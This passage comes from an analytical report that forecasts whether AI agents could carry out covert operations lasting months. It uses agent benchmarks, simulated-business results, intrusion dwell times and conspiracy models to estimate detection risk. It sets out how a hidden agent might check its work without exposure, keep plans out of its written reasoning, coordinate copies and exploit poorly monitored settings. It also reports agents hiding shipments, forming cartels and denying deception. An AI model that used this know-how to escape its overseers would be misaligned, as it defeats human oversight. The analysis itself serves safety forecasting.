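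These figures do not show how often agents recover from errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed its mistake and undone it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study is more informative about why the runs failed. In about 60 of the 95, there was evidence of the error but no agent acted on it, and in about 27 there was no such evidence. A more attentive model might therefore improve a great deal on ordinary work but gain less in an operation whose worst errors leave no evidence to notice.

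The runs were also short. Among the annotated runs from the larger of the two collections, the median length was 33 steps for systems designed by hand and nine for systems assembled by software. A fresh copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated each run, and it rated its confidence as high in only 38 cases. An annotator that knows a run has failed may find the neglected evidence more obvious than it was at the time. Still, Claude's annotations fit the human labels reasonably well. In 88 of the runs, human annotators had marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, and Claude placed the origin of the fault before that step in 37 of them.

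Wang, Wen and colleagues obtained one result by searching the text of the larger collection, without relying on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the collection's 58 runs by hand-designed systems, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The coordinating agent could not have noticed this mistake because it was no longer running. A months-long operation would offer many opportunities for such failures, which an agent can guard against only by anticipating them.

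### When passing the test is not enough

Work can pass every available test and still be bad. In 2025, METR scored agents' work both automatically and holistically, with a person judging whether the work as a whole was good enough to use, and found that agents did substantially worse on the holistic measure. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real programming problems. They cited poor code quality and breaches of project conventions.

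If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time. An agent that also failed some tests at every length would always fall below half, so it would have no 50% horizon by that standard. In practice, the rejection rate may vary with task length, and maintainers also reject changes by people. An agent can often fix the faults behind a rejection once a reviewer has described them. But an agent secretly altering a company's software needs to avoid close review, and a change that breaks the project's conventions invites it.

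Lee notes that people might not agree on whether the result of a completed task is good. METR included tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update on abilities relevant to AI research, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying MIT Technology Review's report. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

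An agent that designs a test gets no error message if the test is pointless. It has to judge its own work as a knowledgeable stranger would, and a covert agent has a similar problem when it judges whether its behaviour looks normal. The result is therefore some evidence that an agent can have a long time horizon on scored tasks and still judge poorly when feedback is slow or unclear. It is weaker evidence about deception, because designing a useful test of AI ability requires originality that behaving normally mostly doesn't.

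A score of zero also can't show a trend. If no model has yet produced a useful test, several generations of models may have come steadily closer while the score stayed at zero.

### Whether rising horizons already include better recovery

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If they are right, METR's trend already includes progress in recovering from errors, and a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for errors may be counting the same difficulty twice.

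This reply is strong for errors that produce a visible failure. An agent that gave up or repeated itself whenever a test failed could not complete a ten-hour programming task. The reply also covers some errors that nobody points out. METR's agents have to decide when their work is finished without knowing the score, so an agent that checks its work carefully will have a longer horizon than one that does not. The improvement on METR's messier tasks, some of which have no easy way to verify a result, also supports this.

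Such checking can greatly improve an agent's chance of success. Consider an operation with 100 points at which an uncorrected error would make the operation fail, and an agent that is 99% reliable at each point. Finding and repairing nine in ten of its errors would raise the agent's chance of success from 37% to 90%.

In METR's evaluations, an agent can check its work as often as its time and text limits allow. To check its work, a covert agent may have to open a file, query a server or ask a question without an ordinary reason to do so. If it checks at all 100 points and each check carries an independent 0.5% risk of exposing it, its overall chance of success falls from 90% to 55%, which is still better than not checking. If the risk is above about 0.9% per check, it has a better chance if it doesn't check. Two agents with the same time horizon could therefore have very different chances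 of success, depending on whether their jobs give them ordinary reasons to check.

The reply does not apply to errors that the agent has no way to discover, such as leaving a record it does not know exists. The agent must avoid these in advance by knowing how the organisation monitors its systems. Some of that foresight may help on METR's tasks, but there the agent can usually find what it needs in the task's files and instructions.

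The trend for silent errors could still keep pace with the trend for visible ones. Developers could plant hidden mistakes in ordinary scored tasks, much as Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's history, and reward agents that find them. A program could then score whether agents found these mistakes, even though nothing in the task pointed them out. Agents would learn to look for the kinds of mistake developers thought to plant, and some of that habit would probably carry over to other kinds.

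## Long runs and repeated sessions: memory, goals and time-keeping

An agent that makes a mistake in the first week of an operation without noticing may not see the effects until the fifth week, in a different session. To trace them back to the mistake, it has to know what it did a month earlier. Months-long operations therefore depend on memory across sessions, which METR's runs hardly test.

### How a project outlasts a session

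*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory, which people often treat as the same thing. A task is long if it takes many steps, a model has a long context if it can attend to a lot of text at once, and a system has long-term memory if information from one session is available in a later one. An agent with a huge context window may still retain nothing between sessions. It is also possible that an agent gets through a long task with a small context window because its harness, the software around the model, keeps condensing what has happened so far.

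In condensing, the model summarises the older text when its context fills up, then continues from the summary. The agent loses whatever did not seem important at the time, and the losses compound when later summaries draw on earlier ones. If each day's summary kept 99% of the details that would matter later, 74% of them would survive 30 days, compared with 21% if each summary kept 95%.

Files don't decay in this way, since a plan saved to disk reads the same after 30 sessions as after one. But a file helps only if the agent wrote the right things down and opens it again. With a large archive, the agent may rely on retrieval. The harness converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the agent's query. But the agent has to think of making the query, and an agent that has forgotten a false statement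 it made to an engineer has no reason to search for it before talking to her again.

An agent can also end a session by writing a hand-over note on where the work stands. The agent in the next session cannot ask what the note meant, and the note omits anything that happened after it was written. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that when current frameworks restore an agent from a saved state, it can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. They add that a stored item can be intact and still be wrong, so memory can preserve a false assumption.

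Chen and colleagues call one complete attempt at a task an episode, which may extend over several sessions. A METR run is one episode in one session. If a task does not fit in the context window, the agent's success depends partly on its summaries and files, so a long time horizon is some evidence of competent note-taking. But METR does not pause the agent halfway, let other people change the files for two weeks, and then restart it.

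Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, describe this as a difference in "work persistence". METR's tasks are at the low end of their scale, where an agent's responsibility ends when it hands in its product. Further up, the agent must carry its state across waiting periods and work out which parts of the job are still open. An operation that needs one small change a month would be high on this scale even though it involves little work.

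The benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval directly test what models remember from long conversation histories, and TReMu tests reasoning about time across several dialogues. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes such tests as asking when something happened or whether a piece of information is still relevant. An agent that resumes a project has a harder job, because it has to realise unprompted that an old fact matters and then decide what to do about it. Good recall of conversations is therefore necessary for a long operation but far from sufficient.

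### A simulated year in business

Simulated businesses come closer to testing this, because a decision about stock or prices can have consequences much later. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, started this line of work with a simulated vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists later simulations of a supermarket, single online shops and groups of shops that share a warehouse.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an AI agent $500 and a vending machine to run. The agent researched products, emailed wholesalers, set prices, paid a daily fee of $2 and instructed a sub-agent to restock the machine. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined sales from prices, season and weather. Each step was easy, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages, took five to ten hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words).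 Most of these tokens were probably repeats, because the model processed its recent history again at every step. It had access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of that history, but it could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable archive.

The results from early 2025 are dated, but they show how long runs can fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 against $844 for the one person who tried the task, yet every model had runs that collapsed. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated orders as delivered when they had not arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a larger window might not have prevented them. Sonnet also wrote a long summary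 in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs puts the average output at 60 to 100 million tokens. The table shows some scores from September 2026, averaged over five or six runs per model.

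| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test every model's activity fell sharply after about 120 simulated days. This is progress on the weakness that Vending-Bench was built to expose. It also makes the scores a less direct measure of memory, because the leading models stand out partly by bargaining well and finding cheaper suppliers, and a model with perfect memory would still score badly if it overpaid for stock.

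According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what Astra made.

### What a simulated month is worth

A simulated year involves less work than its length suggests. The person in the original test got through 67 simulated days in five hours. At that rate, a year would take about 27 hours of human time, within the range of METR's longest tasks. The extra bargaining in the second version would add hours, but probably not enough to make it a month's work.

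A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can keep thousands of small, linked decisions consistent, as many parts of a covert operation would require. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could operate over months of calendar time. The agent skips to the next morning by calling a tool, and nothing happens overnight except what the simulation generates. The model and its harness also stay the same throughout the simulated year, while a real agent might find that a password had changed, a new manager had arrived or its own model had been updated. Scores also depend heavily on chance. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that two runs by the same agent can go differently because a language model writes the suppliers' replies.

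Agents have done worse in real businesses. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an earlier Claude model ran a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal's offices with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and run them in the real world. As of early December 2026, fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and all fifteen had lost money. These losses don't necessarily reflect poor memory, because finding a profitable idea is harder than running a machine that is already installed. They are still a reason not to treat simulated profits as a forecast of real ones.

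### Keeping to a goal

An agent must also keep pursuing the same result throughout the operation. In the original Vending-Bench, Sonnet abandoned the business it was supposed to run, and OpenAI's o3-mini spent long stretches just waiting for the next day. The steady activity of the best models in the newer version suggests that they hold on to the goal much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly claims that Astra is better at keeping track of the original request than earlier models, which sometimes lost sight of it after mistaking a steering message for a new goal. OpenAI does not present this claim as the result of a controlled experiment.

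However, an assigned goal is easier to keep than a covert one. Vending-Bench 2 states the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model normally sees at every step. Nobody would restate a covert goal at the start of each session, so the agent would have to find it in its notes or arrive at it again from its own tendencies.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. The report describes no such policy in Claude Opus 5.5's games against other models, where it considered colluding with them about thirty times but never did. Its predecessor, Opus 5, proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games.

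A model's habits can thus lead it to the same decision repeatedly, possibly without a written plan. This gives some support to the idea that copies of a model could pursue a shared aim without writing it down. But a model can decide afresh each time to turn down a cartel, while later steps in a long plan may depend on what happened in earlier ones. Grok's written policy is closer to what a long operation would need, and Andon Labs could quote it because the company reads the models' notes.

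According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. This denial does not show that the model had kept track of its deception, since a model that denied every accusation would have given the same answer. Researchers could test this by asking for details that the model could give only if it had maintained a consistent false account.

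### Keeping time

An operation with long pauses also requires an agent to judge and control how long it works. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including programming, web research and office work. They gave each agent every task three times, with an instruction to work for a set period. The periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock and stop whenever they chose. In the table, Codex is OpenAI's own harness and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

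| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time for a request 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the instruction. It adjusted its working time much more on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Astra and Fable on a smaller set of tasks, most of the gap between the two models remained, so the gap comes mainly from the models themselves.

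Even when Astra stopped on time, it had often stopped making progress earlier. Among 49 of its runs that ended on time, on tasks that required actions and not just an answer, it was still making progress near the end in 11. It rechecked earlier work in 24, and in the other 14 it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. Asking for the longest working time produced a better score than asking for the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

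An agent that can act only once a month has to be able to wait, even though sleeping during ordinary work wastes an employer's time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors. But they consider control over time a safety concern, and cite a public investigation into agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. These agents used an outside signal to try to find out when their runs would end, and shared information between runs through public wikis. A harness that deletes an agent's files after each session would not remove information stored on such sites.

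The agents rely heavily on written clues to judge elapsed time. When asked how long a finished run had taken, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with its full record and 5.38 after the researchers had removed timestamps and similar clues. An agent returning after three weeks could look up the date, so this is a minor obstacle. Planning is harder. The agents' forecasts of how long a task would take them were typically off by factors of 2.6 to 3.8, and were mostly too high. An agent with a brief chance to act unobserved might wrongly conclude that it had too little time, or misjudge which steps would fit.

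The evidence covers days at most. Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and 60 hours is about a twelfth of a month. Every run was a single session, so the results cover working or waiting within a run, but not starting a new session with only a note to explain what to do next.

### Whether these abilities rise with the time horizon

If memory and time-keeping improved in step with time horizons, METR's trend would already include much of the progress that long operations require. A direct test would compare the same models' METR horizons and scores on these benchmarks, but AgentTime's main experiments cover only three models, which is too few for a useful correlation.

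Andon Labs plots Vending-Bench 2 scores against release dates, which allows an indirect comparison with METR's time horizons. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and a straight line fits the data closely (R² = 0.95). If horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling has coincided with about $3,000 of extra profit. But almost any two abilities that improve over time will appear to rise together, even if neither helps the other. Profit has also grown linearly, which in the long run is much slower than repeated doubling. At $822 a month, the best model would need almost five years to reach the estimated $63,000. Exponential growth on METR's chart can therefore accompany linear growth on another measure of long work. This does not show that memory is falling behind, because dollars are no more a natural unit of ability than hours are.

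A later model can be worse at running a business for a simulated year than an earlier one from the same company. Claude Fable 5.1 made less than half as much as Opus 5, and less than the older Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 also made less than Opus 5, but the gap is smaller than the margin of about $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

The three models that took both Vending-Bench 2 and AgentTime's main tests finished in the same order on each: Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, then Fable 5.1. This might be because some developers are better than others at training a general ability to manage long runs. It might also be luck, since three models would finish in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six.

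### Written notes or continual learning

The case for written notes is that the best models already use them to get through thousands of messages, and that harnesses are improving. Xu and colleagues report that, with suitable orchestration, programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code can support projects that last several days and span multiple sessions. On this view, an agent could work for a month with more notes and better habits, without a new kind of AI.

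The way an agent carries information forward can greatly affect its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the agent must discover for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context. Much of what looks like a model's weakness may therefore come from its harness, which developers can change without training a new model. The result also counts against the simplest version of the argument, because the notes Astra chose to keep were evidently not enough.

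The opposing view is that long projects require continual learning, in which experience changes the model itself and not just its files. Notes contain only what their author could put into words. METR's contractors were far slower than maintainers at the same repairs, and a briefing document probably would not have closed the gap. An agent that starts each session from notes resembles a well-briefed contractor, however many sessions came before. *AutoVend* mentions newer benchmarks that test whether agents turn accumulated experience into reusable abilities, which is more relevant here than whether they can recall a fact.

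Agents can quickly reread a very long briefing at the start of every session, so notes may replace more of an expert's familiarity for an agent than for a person. How much more is unknown. Chen and colleagues list, as one of the field's main open problems, how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. The evidence supports relying on notes for routine work whose state fits into records, such as stock levels and unpaid bills. It is much thinner for work that depends on a month's acquaintance with a particular organisation, including knowing what its staff would find odd.

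If an agent can sustain a long covert operation with written notes alone, such operations could become feasible sooner, but the notes would leave text that overseers can read. If it also needs continual learning, its knowledge of the plan could end up in the model's weights, where overseers would find it much harder to inspect. The agent would then depend on training that its developers control, and could not be sure that its aims would survive the next update.

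## Evidence on how long secrecy lasts

The longer an agent carries a plan from one session to the next, the more chances its overseers have to find it. Time horizons don't measure this risk. METR's task descriptions don't mention anyone the agent must hide its work from, and neither does Newsroom America's account of the November 2026 update. Published tests of whether agents can conceal their actions are much shorter than a months-long operation. For now, any estimate of how long an AI could keep an operation secret must rely on simple models and on records of how long people have kept secrets.

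### Two ways to fail

The risk of failing at the work and the risk of discovery are what statisticians call competing risks. The first depends mainly on human time and the second on calendar time. If the detection hazard is constant and the two risks are independent, the chance of success is

P = S × e^(−dT)

where S is the chance of doing the work, d is the detection hazard per day and T is the length of the operation in days.

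If overseers discover such operations at a constant rate d, and find half of them within 90 days, then d = ln 2 / 90, or about 0.77% a day. At that rate, 79% of operations would remain undiscovered after 30 days and 25% after 180 days. For an operation to have a 90% chance of staying hidden for 180 days, the median time to discovery would have to exceed three years.

The table applies this hazard to two operations. The first is ten hours of work spread over six months. The second is a working month of 167 hours, which an agent working around the clock at five times human speed finishes in a day and a half. The chances of completing the work come from the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8.

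| Operation | Time horizon | Work done | Still hidden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of work over 180 days | 16 hours | 59% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 hours of work over 180 days | 32 hours | 72% | 25% | 18% |
| 167 hours of work in 1.4 days | 16 hours | 13% | 99% | 13% |
| 167 hours of work in 1.4 days | 32 hours | 21% | 99% | 21% |

At a 16-hour horizon, the two operations are about equally likely to succeed, but the short one is limited mainly by the amount of work and the six-month one by the risk of detection. Doubling the horizon raises the short operation's chance of success by more than half and barely changes the long one's. However long horizons become, the six-month operation's chance cannot exceed 25% unless d falls or the agent finds a way to finish sooner. METR's trend could therefore continue for years without much changing the odds of an operation whose main difficulty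 is staying unnoticed.

Delays make discovery more likely for the same reason. If an operation planned for 30 days took 90, its chance of staying hidden would drop from 79% to 50%.

Dividing the work among copies may not reduce the risk of discovery either. Suppose ten copies finish in a tenth of the time, but each runs the same daily risk as one copy working alone, and the discovery of one exposes them all. The daily risk is then ten times as high but lasts a tenth as long, so the total risk is unchanged. Dividing the work helps only if some of the risk comes from the passage of time rather than from what each copy does.

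### If the hazard is not constant

A median time to discovery doesn't determine how the risk is spread over time. In each row of the next table, overseers have discovered half of the operations by day 90.

| How discovery happens | Hidden at 30 days | Hidden at 180 days | Hidden at 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 79% | 25% | 6% |
| An audit every 90 days that finds half | 100% | 25% | 6% |
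| Traces accumulate, so the hazard rises steadily from zero | 93% | 6% | About 0.001% |
| Half of operations are in well-watched places, half in poorly watched ones | 73% | 39% | 29% |

The last row assumes a constant hazard in each kind of place, with median survival of 30 days in well-watched places and 467 days in poorly watched ones. The average hazard falls over time only because the surviving operations are increasingly those in poorly watched places. Success rates on METR's tasks can show a falling average hazard for the same reason, as the easy cases survive. In the last row, an operation that has survived six months therefore has a 75% chance of surviving another six, compared with 25% if the average hazard stays constant.

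The two risks may also be linked. Careless organisations probably make the work easier and discovery less likely. Suppose that in half of organisations an agent has an 80% chance of doing the work and an 80% chance of staying hidden, and in the other half both chances are 20%. Each chance averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the agent would actually succeed 34% of the time. If the methods most likely to work are also the most conspicuous, a higher chance of doing the work comes with a lower chance of staying hidden. If one chance is 80% and the other is 20% in each half, the success rate falls to 16%.

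An agent that works twice as fast might finish a 180-day operation in 90 days, which would raise its chance of staying hidden from 25% to 50% if d stayed the same. But d will rise with the pace if detection depends more on what the agent does than on how much time passes. Doubling d would cancel the benefit exactly, and quadrupling it would cut the chance to 6%. Working many times faster than people therefore helps an agent avoid detection by a yearly audit, but may make it easier to catch with software that flags unusual activity. No published measurement shows which effect is larger for AI agents over periods of months.

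### How long intruders stay hidden

The best current figures on how long people stay hidden under some kind of monitoring come from break-ins to computer networks. Security companies record the dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 in the previous edition. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the incident-response company in 2025.

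However, the average case is a poor guide to patient intruders. Mandiant found that criminal groups aimed for immediate impact, while espionage groups and insiders aimed to stay as long as possible. A criminal who locks a company's files and demands money has no further use for secrecy, so a short dwell time may mean only that the operation was quick. *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of the findings by another security company, Positive Technologies, puts the dwell time in espionage cases at up to four months.

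If the chance of discovery were the same each day and the median time to discovery were 14 days, only about one intrusion in 380 would remain undiscovered after four months. That is hard to reconcile with Mandiant (2026), which attributes the higher median to a subset of intruders who stay undetected for longer, often on equipment that lacks standard monitoring. The pattern is closer to the mixture of well-watched and poorly watched places in the table above. It suggests that where an operation takes place may matter more than how many hours of skilled work the intruder can do.

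The sample also includes only intrusions that somebody discovered. It therefore misses the most successful ones, and the true longest dwell times are probably longer than those recorded. It may also miss very short intrusions, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call in an outside investigator. That would skew the recorded times upward. These two errors could differ greatly in size, and counting more incidents of the same kind would not correct either.

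### How long conspiracies last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, considers secrets that many people share for years. He assumes that a leak by any participant, deliberate or accidental, is enough to end a conspiracy. The probability that it has failed after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year. The detection hazard φ stays constant while N does and rises as N grows.

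Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives a lower limit for p.

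| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Lowest estimate of p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest of these values, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years. Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would collapse quickly. By the same formula, though, small groups can apparently keep secrets for much longer than the few months a covert operation might need.

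Grimes's numbers are not very reliable, as he partly acknowledges. He could use only conspiracies that had been exposed, which may bias p upwards, and he ignored discovery by outsiders, which makes secrets look safer than they are. The head counts are very rough. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. For the FBI case, he counted 500 forensic staff, although 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. He also dated the secret from 1992 instead of 1932, when the laboratory was founded. Counting only the 28 agents would raise the estimate of p almost eighteenfold, while dating the secret from 1932, which makes it 66 years long, would lower it more than tenfold. Reasonable-sounding choices about one case can therefore change p by a factor of about 200.

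The formula itself has two faults, though neither matters much for small groups over a few months. First, φ can never exceed one a year, so even a million conspirators would have about a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year. Second, if a secret needs no new participants, the probability of failure can fall as those who know it die, even though a secret that has come out can't become secret again. In Grimes's example with 5,000 people, that probability peaks at 38% after 29 years and then declines. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, removes the decline by adding up the hazard over the whole period.

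A more serious difficulty is that these groups were institutions keeping secrets from the public, whereas an AI carrying out a covert operation would be hiding from the institution that runs it. At the FBI, the scientist Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters about the faulty analysis between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. His superiors therefore knew about the problem years before the public did, which in a covert AI operation would count as discovery.

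The next table converts the human records into detection hazards. It treats each duration as a median and assumes a constant hazard, so it gives only a sense of scale.

| Duration taken as the median | Hazard per day | Still hidden after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions in Mandiant's data) | 5.0% | About 0.01% |
| 90 days (the worked example) | 0.77% | 25% |
| Four months (long espionage cases) | 0.58% | 35% |
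| 6 years (PRISM, FBI forensics) | 0.03% | 94% |
| 25 years (Tuskegee study) | 0.008% | 99% |

If four months is near the upper end for espionage rather than the median, the third row is too favourable to the intruder. Even without that row, the human evidence supports estimates ranging from near-certain discovery to near-certain secrecy for a six-month operation. A forecaster has to decide which of these groups an AI would most resemble.

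### An AI whose actions are logged

Human conspirators can talk in a private room, and intruders can plan an attack on machines the victim never sees, but an AI agent under routine logging has no such place unless it escapes. It runs on computers that its developer or customer controls, which can record every instruction it receives, every action it takes and often its written reasoning. Overseers can keep these records and search them again a year later with better software, so an action that seemed safe when the agent took it can expose the operation long afterwards. Unlike investigators of a suspected spy, overseers can also put a copy of the model in the same situation repeatedly and watch what it does.

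Other differences make secrecy easier for an AI. It has permission to be in the system, and its assigned work gives it ordinary reasons to open files and run programs, so an insider is a better comparison than an outside intruder. The conspiracies Grimes studied ended when a participant spoke out. Copies of one model might include no dissenter, and none has a friend to confide in or a career to protect by confessing. People also expect software to make mistakes, so they may mistake deliberate misconduct for an error and correct it without asking why it happened.

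Logs lead to discovery only if somebody reads them and recognises what they show. Suppose an operation leaves one suspicious entry a week, and reviewers recognise half of those they see. The median time to discovery is 138 weeks, or more than two and a half years, if overseers review a random 1% of entries, but one week if they review every entry, even though the agent and its time horizon are the same.

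The detection hazard, d, thus depends partly on the organisation, which also affects whether the trend in time horizons carries over to covert operations. Cheaper and better AI lets a company review far more of its logs, so d could rise as agents become more capable. It could also fall if agents produce work faster than anyone can check it, or if companies get used to leaving them unsupervised. Human dwell times are little help in predicting which will happen, because a rise from 11 to 14 days between two editions of one company's report is too little data to establish a trend.

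### Reasoning that leaves no text

Most leading models solve hard problems by writing out a chain of thought before they answer, and this is one of the records that overseers can examine. In the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that models were poor at reasoning "except for out loud in English", which people can monitor, but that this might be changing. An agent that wanted to keep a plan out of its chain of thought would have to think it through without the help of writing.

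Researchers have measured how much this constraint reduces performance by applying METR's method to models that must answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems from an earlier study called *Think Fast*. The problems include mathematics, puzzles, programming and questions about strategy. The researchers told Astra not to plan or check its work and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning text.

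Their rough estimate of Astra's 50% horizon under these conditions is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. The horizon is much longer when the model can write out its reasoning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. A 40-hour week is 60 to 160 times as long as the estimated horizon. This ratio is approximate because the two figures come from different tasks, but the same method gives a far shorter horizon under a constraint that matters for secrecy.

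The estimate without written reasoning depends heavily on how many long problem sets Astra is assumed to fail. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the problem sets, and the suite had too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer sets alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no usable upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate would be 43 minutes and the upper end of the interval would be five hours.

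When a commenter asked what justified the assumption, the researchers replied that success on day-long problems without written reasoning seemed implausible, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. That is a sensible argument for assuming some failures on the longest problems, but it doesn't establish how many. Their result supports a horizon well below a working week more strongly than it supports one close to 20 minutes. At 80% reliability, the horizon is one or two minutes.

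The trend in horizons without written reasoning is less clear than their current level. *Think Fast* had predicted, from models released up to April 2026, that these horizons might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to be years ahead of that prediction. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an estimated horizon of three minutes, but its interval ran from under one minute to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range proposed for Astra. Scores on individual problem sets give clearer evidence of progress. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and it scored 92% on a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. If this continues, the ratio between horizons with and without written reasoning will shrink, and a forecast that assumed a fixed delay between them would put the date of unwritten planning too late.

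Readers of the post disagreed about what the figure means for oversight. One argued that in a few minutes of silent thought a person can form the intention to escape and think of harmless-looking first steps, and that an agent can repeat such thinking throughout a long task. Another answered that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are competent and the model did not underperform on purpose. The first argument resembles the case for dividing long projects into short pieces. It works only if each piece of silent planning connects with the previous ones, which single questions with immediate answers don't test.

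In two of the problem sets, Astra had to recognise sabotage in records of agents' work, with a threshold that falsely flagged 1.5% of harmless records. It caught 99% of the sabotage when the records included the agents' written reasoning and 54% when they showed only actions. An operation lasting months would give a monitor many chances to catch it. At a 54% detection rate, an agent facing five reviews of different actions would have a 2% chance of passing them all if the reviews were independent, but a 46% chance if the same blind spot caused every miss.

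## Records from deployed agents: real projects and unauthorised operations

In 2026, AI companies began to publish records of what agents do outside benchmarks. Some cover ordinary research, where a person sets the task and can step in, and others cover break-ins that nobody authorised. The records show how much agents get done in real organisations and how soon people notice when agents do something they shouldn't, but none describes a secret operation that lasted for months.

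### Ordinary research at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published an update on how often coding agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons. If 2.8 hours stands for the shorter group of tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer one (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), the curves through the two rates give these values:

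| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
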